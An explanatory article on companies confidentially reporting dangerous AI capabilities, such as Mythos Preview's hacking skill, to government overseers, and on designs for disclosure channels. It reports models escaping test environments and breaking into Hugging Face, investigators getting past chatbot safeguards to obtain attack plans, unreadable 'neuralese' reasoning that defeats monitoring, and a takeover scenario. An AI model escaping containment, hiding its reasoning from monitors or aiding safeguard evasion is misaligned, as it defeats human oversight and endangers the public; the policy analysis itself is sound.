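# Confidential Reporting of Dangerous AI Capabilities to a Few Government Overseers

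## What it means to report a dangerous AI capability in confidence

In confidential reporting of dangerous AI capabilities, the company that built an AI model tells a small group of government officials, but not the public, that the model can do something that could cause large-scale harm. The usual examples are breaking into critical computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon. The company could instead publish what it knows or tell no one. The officials, called overseers, are not allowed to share the information, and the arrangement depends on them to judge it.

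Two frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, did something close to this on 23 April 2026. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) each briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, the US House panel whose remit includes civilian cyber defence, on new models with advanced hacking skills. The sessions were separate and classified, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

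Little of the content is public. An unnamed committee aide told Axios that the companies discussed recent models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and that the sessions also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios reported no test results. Anthropic had just announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for its GPT-5.4-Cyber.

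The listeners could write memos to their members, prepare a hearing or help draft a bill, but they could not order either company to hold a model back. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, was probably describing this modest role accurately when he told Axios that such meetings help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions".

### How a developer learns that a model is dangerous

Developers train a language model, mostly on enormous amounts of text, without specifying its abilities, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. These tests are called evaluations. Developers describe a new model in a long public document called a system card, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview shows the testing routine well.

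Anthropic's testers take several snapshots of the model during training and also test a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide an ability. On the automated tests for chemical and biological risks, they record the highest score from any snapshot. In slower tests, specialists probe the model for help with weapons. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to construct a catastrophic scenario, which Anthropic then had assessed for feasibility. A designated officer weighs the results against thresholds, which are written descriptions of how able a model must be before the risk changes in kind. A model meets one threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers expert-backed teams and novel weapons, with damage far beyond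 that of COVID-19. In the scenario trial, no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the higher threshold but found it hard to be confident about the lower one.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore takes some judgment. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied on trends and the impressions of its own staff. The ability that worried the company most was not covered by these thresholds. Without human help, the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic withheld the model for that reason, but noted that its own safety policy did not require it to. If a law had required developers to report only when a model crossed a threshold in their own policies, it might well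 not have covered the capability that led Anthropic to go to the committee.

A model can also be dangerous before release. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of an unreleased model, and at a frontier developer this can mean a great many copies writing code and operating company systems. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use.

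Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but that it had no plans to offer to anyone outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule requiring notice before release would not apply to such a model.

### Five questions about any confidential report

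A confidential report is information about a model that a developer gives to named officials who may not publish it. Such reports can differ enormously in value, depending mostly on what the developer reports, when, and to whom, what duty of secrecy the officials are under, and what power they have to respond.

A developer can report a bare claim ("this model finds serious flaws in every major browser"), the test results behind the claim, or the safeguards it proposes. An overseer who hears only the claim has to take it on trust. The aide's description of the April briefings fits any of these. Anthropic had published its system card sixteen days earlier, so some of what the staff heard from that company may already have been public, and it is unknown how much more they were told.

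The 23 April briefing came late, at least for Anthropic, whose staff had by then been using versions of Mythos Preview for 58 days. Officials in the executive branch had heard earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic official, the company briefed senior people across the government on the model's full offensive and defensive abilities before any external release. Anthropic also told Axios that it regularly briefs congressional staff, so Congress may have heard earlier too. Developers can also brief officials sooner. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers in July on upcoming models.

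The companies briefed committee staff, but OpenAI also held several other briefings with House and Senate committees that week and one with the White House. When Anthropic returned on 13 May to give the committee's members a live demonstration, several important members were absent. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* lists among them the committee's top Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, one of whom was to get a summary from staff. In practice, the staff may be the overseers. Other arrangements exclude staff, most famously the notice of the most sensitive covert actions given to the Gang of Eight, a group of congressional leaders.

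A developer that reports voluntarily also chooses whom to tell. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that on the day of the Mythos announcement, an Anthropic official said the company had been briefing the Commerce Department, among others, but would not say whether it had told the Pentagon anything. Anthropic was feuding with the Pentagon at the time.

The *duty of secrecy* in April came from classification, which restricts what attendees may repeat and exposes them to prosecution if they repeat it unlawfully. It is unclear whether the classified material included the companies' own findings or only government intelligence discussed alongside them. The meetings themselves were evidently not secret, since the aide and both companies discussed them with a reporter. A session that is closed but not classified binds people less. After one closed demonstration,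 Garbarino told the press that Anthropic had instructed Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money, and that it did. The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) relays his account. Committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing in May.

The last question is about *power to respond*, and the April briefings gave the staff very little. The staff had no legal right to stop an activity until they consented. Their committee could hold hearings, demand documents and write legislation, all of which take time. It also could not count on being told again. Six days after the briefings, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) column complained that the federal government required "zero transparency" of AI companies, and the aide called the sessions "proactive engagement". More than seven months later, witnesses at a House hearing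 on a wave of hacks by AI agents were still asking Congress to make testing and incident reports compulsory. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported that members at the hearing promised investigations and that a bipartisan group had outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill with new disclosure duties and channels to government.

### What a confidential report is not

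Several other practices move information about dangerous models, and people often discuss them together with this one.

A public system card differs from a confidential report in its audience. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long, and its readers are free to discuss it. In whistleblowing, individuals rather than the company decide to disclose. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were hard to control, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises. Employees can also raise such concerns with officials privately, but the overseer then receives information the company did not choose to share, which may differ considerably from the company's own account.

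Incident reporting covers events that have already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models; Anthropic and Meta separately reported similar escapes during internal testing, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes. Incident reporting overlaps with capability reporting, because an escape during a test is also evidence of what the model can do next time. But a duty to report only incidents lets a developer say nothing about a dangerous ability until something goes wrong.

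With pre-release access, officials test the model themselves before customers or the public can use it. A briefing alone does not allow this. Anthropic was already briefing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence in the United States, about Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April. Two weeks later CISA still could not use the model, though other agencies could, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The agency had only the company's description and no means of its own to check it. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA got full access only around June, and without clear instructions from the White House on what to do with it.

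Licensing lets the government block a release, a power that those briefed in April lacked. An American drug company, for example, must submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration and get approval before it can sell a new medicine. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a federal review of AI models before release, but participation is voluntary, so the review is not a licensing system.

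### A leaked briefing and a public report with pages withheld

Anthropic's early warnings to the executive branch did not stay private. On 29 March, nine days before the company announced Mythos Preview, an earlier column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series (2026) revealed that Anthropic was telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Under the definition above, the warnings were still confidential reports if the officials were obliged to keep them secret when they received them, even if they later broke that obligation. However, Axios credited "top AI and government officials" for its wider account, so some of the information may have come from the industry. If a developer briefs officials in confidence and then tells a reporter, it has made its conclusion public while keeping its evidence private, and outsiders can neither check the claim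 nor do much to protect themselves.

Leaks can also change the content of a confidential report. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), Mark Warner told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), had briefed him and the other leader of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos. At a public hearing on 11 June, Warner said, citing Rudd, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, according to Finley (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos model found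 vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The public had no good way to learn whether the model had broken into the systems or only found vulnerabilities in them.

The opposite case is a public report that omits the details that matter most to an expert. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In less than twelve hours of testing, its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and assembled largely viable plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 16 October 2026 and released it publicly on 18 November. The report withholds the prompts and the methods for bypassing the safeguards, and does not name the platforms in its detailed findings, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks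 During Testing* explains. A GAO official said the agency left out the prompts and attack recipes for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

A developer could publish as GAO did, with a frank summary and the dangerous detail removed. Whether the removed part amounts to a confidential report depends on where it goes. If Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO study, or an agency with expertise in explosives also received the methods, there was a confidential report as well as a public one, and the five questions apply to the confidential one. If the methods stayed in GAO's files, nobody outside GAO could judge them, and the public version was the only report.

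## Why tell a few officials and not the public

When GAO published its finding about the four chatbots but withheld the prompts, it told the public about a weakness without explaining how to use it. A developer that reports in confidence withholds the finding as well. The case for doing so needs four premises:

1. Publishing some findings about what a model can do helps attackers or rivals.
2. Officials who hear early can prepare defences.
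3. Developers say more when their words stay private.
4. The officials who hear will act in the public interest.

Reporting privately to officials makes sense only if publication would do harm or make developers less frank, and if the officials can act on a warning. If the officials put their own interests or the company's first, a private report could be worse than silence, since the company could later say that the government knew.

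### Which findings help an attacker

An information hazard is a risk of harm from true information becoming known. In the simplest case, someone who already wants to make a harmful biological agent learns a detail they were missing. Publicity can also do harm without revealing any details, by drawing attention to a kind of misuse that few people had considered. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists another category, information that is harmless until a later advance makes it dangerous.

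The strongest argument for secrecy is that a developer can later publish what it has kept private, but it can't take back what it has published. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) applies the same reasoning to infectious-disease data that could help AI design deadly viruses. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat such data like sensitive health records.

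A finding about a model combines three pieces of information that don't all need the same secrecy. The first is that a capability exists, for example that the model can find unknown flaws in web browsers. The second is how strong the capability is, such as how often the model succeeds and whether it beats a professional. The third is which prompts, software tools or extra training bring the capability out.

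Attackers most need to know how to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes similar distinctions for tests of biological risk. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends publishing the main findings, including benchmark scores and a general risk level such as medium or critical. It would share detailed methods and fully specified threats only within trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers. Ways to exploit a specific model would go only to people who need them to make a decision, such as the developer or national security officials.

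The Forum's experts disagreed even on whether developers should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing. Many wanted the methods published, since a score means little to readers who don't know how hard the testers tried. The Forum's compromise was that developers might publish the hours spent and the general approach.

Developers can usually publish the existence of a capability and its rough strength, though the Forum makes an exception for a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat. Publishing is riskier when the public can already use the model, because attackers who learn of the capability then know what to try. While the model is still inside the company, they can do little with the news except try to steal the model.

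The best objection to secrecy is that it often keeps information from the public but not from the strongest adversaries. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he points out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to learn of American advances whether or not the American public does.

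This objection is good when the adversary is a state with a large spy service, but terrorist groups don't have one, and neither do rival companies, as a commenter under the essay noted. The commenter feared that publishing internal scores and opening models to outsiders would point competitors to the right research and help them raise money. Another replied that the industry and its investors mostly know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because credible sources are lacking. That reply seems right about the existence of a capability, but less so about the methods behind it. The premise therefore supports keeping methods secret, but only occasionally supports hiding that a capability exists.

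### What officials can do with a warning

Government agencies need time to patch their own systems, warn power companies, buy medical supplies and find out whether other developers' models have the same ability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues) starts from the premise that reducing the risks of frontier systems requires up-to-date and reliable information about them, and the developer has that information first.

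How much time a warning could give officials is uncertain. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that developers typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after internal use began, although the ability may have appeared earlier, during training. Officials get most of that time only if the developer tells them soon after the capability appears.

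Officials also have to be able to use the warning. CISA is a discouraging example, because it was briefed on Mythos Preview well before it got full access to the model. Much of the defence happens outside government anyway, done by people such as the browser makers who write patches and the hospital technicians who install them. The warning won't reach these people if officials aren't allowed to tell them anything.

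Officials could instead give each defender the part it needs. Software researchers already do something similar through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. If officials are free to share information this way and an agency has the staff to act on it, early warning is probably the best reason to have a confidential channel.

Confidential reporting still leaves outsiders unable to judge the response. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that, with capabilities advancing fast, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately. It may also be the only way for them to know whether the officials who receive the reports are doing so.

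### Whether privacy makes developers frank

A company has a reason to write less if it expects its words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Some of the strongest opponents of secrecy partly accept this. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and developers make nearly all their research public. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), concedes that such openness might discourage companies from studying how their models misbehave, because they could no longer hide embarrassing results.

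METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, privately collected information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report, which concerned the risk that people lose control of AI systems. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR staff member for Planned Obsolescence, describes the process. Every question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and METR received "a Very Official Response". A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

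The secrecy also made METR's own thinking worse. For months, only a tiny group could see and discuss everything, and it found new considerations as soon as it could talk to more of its peers. One employee spent three weeks on an exercise that nobody else at METR knew the details of, and had to avoid revealing anything about it in meetings with his manager.

This is an imperfect test of the premise, because the companies knew that a public report would follow. They could also redact what they had shared from that report, so METR presumably learned more than its readers did. The companies seem to have shared some information because they could keep it private, but they still weren't frank.

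A company may also have a commercial reason to mislead the officials it confides in. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in a form that people can't read. Many researchers would rather keep reasoning readable so that they can monitor it. But a company that thinks neuralese will put it ahead has a reason to convince government auditors that the technique is less dangerous than it sounds. The company would gain less from defending neuralese if every competitor could see and copy it. Confidentiality removes the fear of embarrassment but not this commercial motive, so a legal duty to report, with penalties for false statements, would probably help more.

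Much of the information doesn't need a private channel. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* calls for transparency requirements covering developers' safety frameworks and system cards, partly to inform the public. The premise that developers are more candid in private matters only for information they would otherwise leave out of these documents.

### Whether the officials will serve the public

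Officials have better reasons than company executives to put the public first. They generally have no stake in the company's success, and voters or elected leaders can remove them. Many also have years of experience handling secrets. Kokotajlo's essay is the best argument against trusting officials on these grounds. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, but much of it applies to any capability that a company wants to keep secret.

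Kokotajlo considers a company that has trained AGI and wants to hide it for some months because its leaders fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder, and a forced shutdown. He argues that they will still tell the White House, because a President who first learns of the project from a whistleblower may be alarmed enough to close it. If the company has already briefed him, warned him about China and asked for his help with security, his first thought about the whistleblower will be "Traitor!" The White House can then help to prevent leaks and discredit any that occur. Probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the President's approval.

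The President is now a partner in the project he is supposed to judge. He lacks the expertise to judge it, and any outside expert he consults might leak. A few dozen people therefore check whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group will most likely trust a system it shouldn't, because a very capable system with certain faults would stop people from noticing them. If the system does deserve the group's trust, the group controls something that could help it take over the government. Even well-meaning members might try to keep power because they fear being tried for risks they took earlier.

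The argument's weakest step is its prediction that a company that briefs officials would go on to recruit them. The events of 2026 don't fit this very well. Anthropic was briefing parts of the government while it feuded with the Pentagon, and Senator Warner repeated in public what the head of the NSA had told him. But nobody was offering these officials a share in AGI, and a larger reward is more tempting. The argument is also strongest against a channel that runs only to the executive branch. A company would find it harder to recruit legislators from both parties in addition to executive officials, though the legislators would also need experts.

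Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would speed up a race between developers. He now thinks the race is happening anyway. He would still keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists. But once a model reached set scores, he would have its developer publish its best internal results and a safety case explaining why the developer thinks the system won't endanger the public. The developer would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally.

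One reader asked whether Kokotajlo accepted the risk of misuse, given that AI companies don't share versions of their models without refusals even with academics. Another replied that companies could monitor the researchers with automatic filters, and that misuse by so few people was a small worry, except in biology and perhaps in helping competitors. The first reader then agreed that monitoring could work and suggested that human auditors, with help from AI, could check about 0.1 per cent of the transcripts, but the exchange didn't resolve the concern about biology. A third reader doubted that openness would spread power at all, since the government could take over a project as soon as its developers went public.

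Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, had asked for less. Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed with Kokotajlo about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but they agreed on four measures:

- A developer tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, without explaining how it achieved it.
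- It publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its safety cases, with redactions where necessary, for comment and not for approval.
- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks.

Under the first measure, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, then called the AI Safety Institute, could make the announcement without naming the company. The public would learn the main fact while the government kept the details private. However, each developer would define what counts as a major capability in its own safety plan, so the rule might have missed Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

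*AI 2040* goes much further than either proposal. Its supplement argues that if the information is secret, the only experts officials can consult about it work for the companies they are trying to regulate. Sharing it confidentially with academics and rival companies would help, since rivals have good reason to point out recklessness, but rivals share a bias against industry-wide rules. If everyone can see the evidence, anyone can write a risk analysis for the officials to read.

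The plan's drawback is that it gives away secrets. About 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and auditors released redacted reports, and 14 per cent if nobody could leave or send information out. These are very rough estimates, and were made by people who say they aren't security experts. They are also more about how to build AI, which matters to rivals, than about how to misuse it. Model weights and customers' conversations with chatbots would stay secret.

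One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted knowledge of advanced AI limited to researchers with security clearances. An author replied that this would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks. Few people expect the open version, Plan A, to happen soon. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo. An author also wrote in the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that the plan could work with less transparency.

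Kokotajlo's argument is a strong objection to a channel in which a few officials are the only outsiders who ever learn that a capability exists, though it doesn't require a developer to publish everything.

### A pathogen with no countermeasure

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can help a trained biologist design a pathogen with no vaccine or treatment. They haven't made the pathogen, so they can't be sure the design would work.

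If the developer says nothing and locks the model away, attackers learn nothing from it. This works as long as nobody steals the model and no other company builds one like it. The developer can't rule out either, and if either happens, the world will have lost months it could have spent preparing.

A private report lets the government use those months. Officials could have other companies' models tested for the same ability, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA and improve the detection of outbreaks. Few of the people doing this work would need to know the design, though scientists working on a specific vaccine would. Each additional person told would bring some risk of a leak. For threats of very high magnitude, the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping full descriptions mostly private, even from trusted networks. But if the officials did nothing, nobody outside the small group who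 had been told would know.

The developer could also announce, without giving details, that the model had crossed its highest threshold for biological risk and would not be released. The Forum's guidelines allow researchers to publish the overall risk level once a model crosses a threshold, while keeping most of the rest private. The announcement would give other developers a reason to test for the same ability and legislators a reason to fund defences. It would help an attacker somewhat by revealing that AI can find such a design, but it would not reveal which pathogen to use or how to make it. The public would have to trust the developer's claim unless officials who had seen the evidence confirmed it.

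Publishing the full design and the prompts would let virologists everywhere check the claim and start work on a countermeasure, but attackers could start using the same information that day. Defenders have a fair chance of acting in time against a software flaw, because the software's maker can often release a patch within days. A new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and deliver. Even Kokotajlo doesn't propose publishing this much detail, and Plan A includes a closed database for information that shouldn't be public.

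The best course here is probably to give officials a detailed private report and quickly follow it with a vague public statement. Officials who have seen the report can vouch for the statement, and they will find it harder to ignore the report once the public knows that something is wrong. If the model is already on sale, the developer should block the ability or withdraw the model before saying anything in public, since even a vague statement would lead people to try to use the ability. Staying silent is risky because someone else may discover the same thing, but it is still better than publishing the design.

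### Private first, public later

Developers can also report less extreme findings to officials first, then tell the public after a delay. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a specific vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A single delay is unlikely to suit every part of a finding, though.

The fact that a capability exists should be the first thing made public, once the developer has had time to close off access or strengthen its safeguards and officials have had time to warn the defenders who must act first. After that, secrecy mostly keeps the public uninformed, and it does little good once another company releases a comparable model. If Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months is about right, such a release would usually come before a 12-month delay ended.

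The developer can withhold detailed measurements of the capability's strength until the main defenders have acted, which may take weeks for a software flaw. It should withhold the methods for eliciting the capability until the fix has been shown to work. For the pathogen, that means waiting for a countermeasure, and the developer may never be able to publish the design safely. Someone should also check the hazard again just before publication, because a later advance may have made a previously harmless detail dangerous.

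The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide how long to delay publication, since it has an interest in putting off bad news. Officials may share that interest, especially if they knew about a danger and did little. Governments can be slow to publish even their own rules. For example, the White House's framework for reviewing AI models is unpublished. A better default would be to publish on a fixed date, and to allow an extension only with written reasons and the consent of someone who didn't handle the original report.

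## How a confidential reporting channel would work

A developer that wants to warn the government privately has to know whom to tell and what to tell them, and it will want to know what happens to the information afterwards. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed design for such a channel in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They use "dual-use capabilities" to mean dangerous capabilities, some of which could also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, and revised the design in response to their criticism.

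The channel is meant to give the people who can reduce the danger as much time as possible before anyone else hears of it. Finders discover the dangerous capability, a coordinator collects and sorts the reports, and defenders act on them. O'Brien and colleagues intend the channel as a minimum, so a developer could still call an official it already knows.

### From the finder to the defenders

The finder is usually the developer, whose staff test the model first. It can also be a contractor such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher. Someone outside the company would normally tell the developer, which would then have to report to the coordinator. If the developer did not, the outsider could report to the coordinator directly, with legal protection as a whistleblower.

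The coordinator is a government office that receives all the reports. O'Brien and colleagues considered four places to put it, including CISA and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, but didn't choose one. CISA already ran a system for sharing information about cyber threats. The Institute knew more about AI and wasn't a regulator, so companies might be less wary of it. The office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to process between 100 and 1,000 reports. At first, most reports would come from five to ten companies.

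A report would contain:

- the names of the developer and the model, and how sensitive the information is
- the results of every test for dangerous capabilities, during training and before release, and how thorough the testing was
- current and planned safeguards, including the developer's emergency plans
- how much computing power went into the model, and where the computers are

A developer's report would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which competitors and spies would want to steal. The coordinator would also shield trade secrets from Freedom of Information Act requests, which let the public ask for government records. Developers that failed to report, or reported inaccurately, would face penalties.

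The coordinator then ranks the report by urgency. O'Brien and colleagues would adapt a system that CISA uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, from "Track" for flaws to monitor up to "Act" for the most urgent. The ranking would depend on factors such as how much harm the capability could do and how easily someone could exploit it. Each factor gets a word like "low" or "high" instead of a number, so one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. O'Brien and colleagues left such questions to the government's standards institute, working with industry and researchers.

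Next, the coordinator sends the report to the agency that leads on that risk. The tentative leads are the health department for biological weapons, CISA for hacking, the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons and the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons. No existing agency is an obvious choice for a model that acts on its own or escapes control, so the coordinator would handle those cases itself. Each lead agency runs a working group with other agencies, companies and civil society. If hundreds of people could die, the matter goes to the President and the National Security Council.

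The working group checks the finding and decides what to do. It could have other developers' models tested for the same capability, warn allied governments, or get companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better. The developer could restrict access to the model or pause work on it, and a cloud company could refuse to run it. The design gives nobody a veto, but its list of responses has agencies "request or compel" companies to act, which leaves open whether a company could refuse.

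### The comparison with software flaws

O'Brien and colleagues based their design loosely on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser reports it to the browser's developer. The developer confirms the flaw and sends users a patch, and the researcher then publishes the details. If the flaw affects many companies' products, a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help notify them all.

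The comparison with software flaws fails mainly because a developer often can't patch a capability. A browser still works after its maker fixes a flaw, but a model's ability to find such flaws comes from its programming skill, and the developer may be unable to remove that ability without damaging the skill. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people can get past refusals, as GAO's investigators did. Refusals are weaker still once outsiders have the model's weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that publishes a model's weights after testing its safeguards against biological misuse. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

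Restricting one company's model also doesn't restrict other companies' models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the private period is useful only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. The period ends when other developers catch up, even if defenders aren't ready.

The person who finds a software flaw is often an outsider, who can pressure the company to act by threatening to publish. With a dangerous AI capability, the finder is usually the developer, and if it delays reporting, outsiders may not know enough to complain. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory and to protect employees who go to the coordinator on their own.

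The comparison works best for the flaws that a model finds, since these are in ordinary software and the software's makers can patch them. O'Brien and colleagues' cyber example depends on such patching. In it, a developer reports that an unreleased model is much better than earlier ones at breaking into critical infrastructure, and agencies spend a year using the model to find and fix weaknesses. When a hostile state then builds an equally capable model, its attacks achieve very little.

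In the biological example, researchers find that a protein design tool can produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses that existing DNA screening would miss. According to forecasts, many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The agencies confirm the finding in a military laboratory, ask the developer to check who its users are, and start work on better screening and vaccines. They then have to keep monitoring the capability, because it still exists and continues to spread.

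### One invented report, day by day

O'Brien and colleagues say that developers should have deadlines for reporting, but don't propose any. They cite two deadlines from cybersecurity law as precedents: 72 hours for operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident, and one hour for federal agencies. The days in the following example are therefore guesses. Suppose that Congress has set up the coordinator and made reporting compulsory.

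On day 0, a tester at a frontier developer tests a half-trained model on a simulated electrical substation. In 3 of 20 attempts, the model takes control of the protective relays, the devices that cut the power to a faulty line. She has to decide whether this is a capability or a fluke. The rules may not help her much, because many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The result might go unreported even if nobody intends to hide it. If the previous model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, the change may look too small to mention, but several of the experts warned that danger can build up through small steps like this.

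By day 4 the tester has rerun the test, and the model has succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts. The company limits how many staff can access the weights. Its lawyers then spend several days considering whether the report could leak to competitors or come up in a lawsuit, and the company files it on day 9. If the company had been required to report within 72 hours of the first result, the coordinator would have had a less detailed report by day 3. The earlier report is probably better, since the company could send the rest later.

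The coordinator's staff read the report on day 10. The possible damage is high, but only a few employees can use the model, so the staff rank the report one level below "Act". This ranking is reasonable if the company's security is good, which the staff can't easily check. The report could also be delayed behind others. O'Brien and colleagues worry that vague definitions would lead companies to report too much, for fear of penalties, and overwhelm the office.

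On day 11 the report reaches CISA and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, which belongs to the same working group. CISA wants to run its own test of the model, for which it needs a secure connection and people who understand relays. It confirms the result on day 25. A long delay is most likely at this point, as CISA's wait for Mythos Preview suggests.

CISA alerts the NSC on day 26, because a long blackout could kill hundreds of people. Wasil and colleagues write that a warning can fail to get passed up when a junior official doesn't know whom to call or a senior one doesn't understand why the finding matters. Senior officials are more likely to understand the danger of a blackout than that of, say, a model that has become very good at AI research.

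Two days later, the working group asks the other frontier developers to run the same test. One of them finds the capability in a model that is already on sale. The coordinator raises the rank to "Act", and that developer blocks requests for the capability within 48 hours. Alerting developers to dangers found in each other's models may be the most useful thing the channel does, because no company could learn of them from its own tests alone. But if the government can only ask, a developer can decline to run the test.

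On day 35, CISA tells the relay makers about the flaws that the model found. The first patches are ready on day 70, but utilities have to take equipment out of service to install them, and many expect to need a year. If CISA can't tell the utilities why the patches are urgent, they may wait until the next planned maintenance.

The first developer finishes its model on day 90 and wants to sell it. CISA asks it to wait until the largest utilities have installed the patches. The company agrees to wait a month, then releases the model with safeguards against attacks on relays. The O'Brien design would not have stopped the company from releasing the model on day 90.

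### Designs with other recipients and powers

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose reporting to a wider group. Developers would share evidence of dangerous capabilities with government, independent experts, and other developers that also share their own information. Including the experts would partly answer Kokotajlo's objection that officials who receive secret reports have nobody to consult except the companies. Developers could also limit a report to certain government bodies, such as those that deal with cybersecurity or biosecurity.

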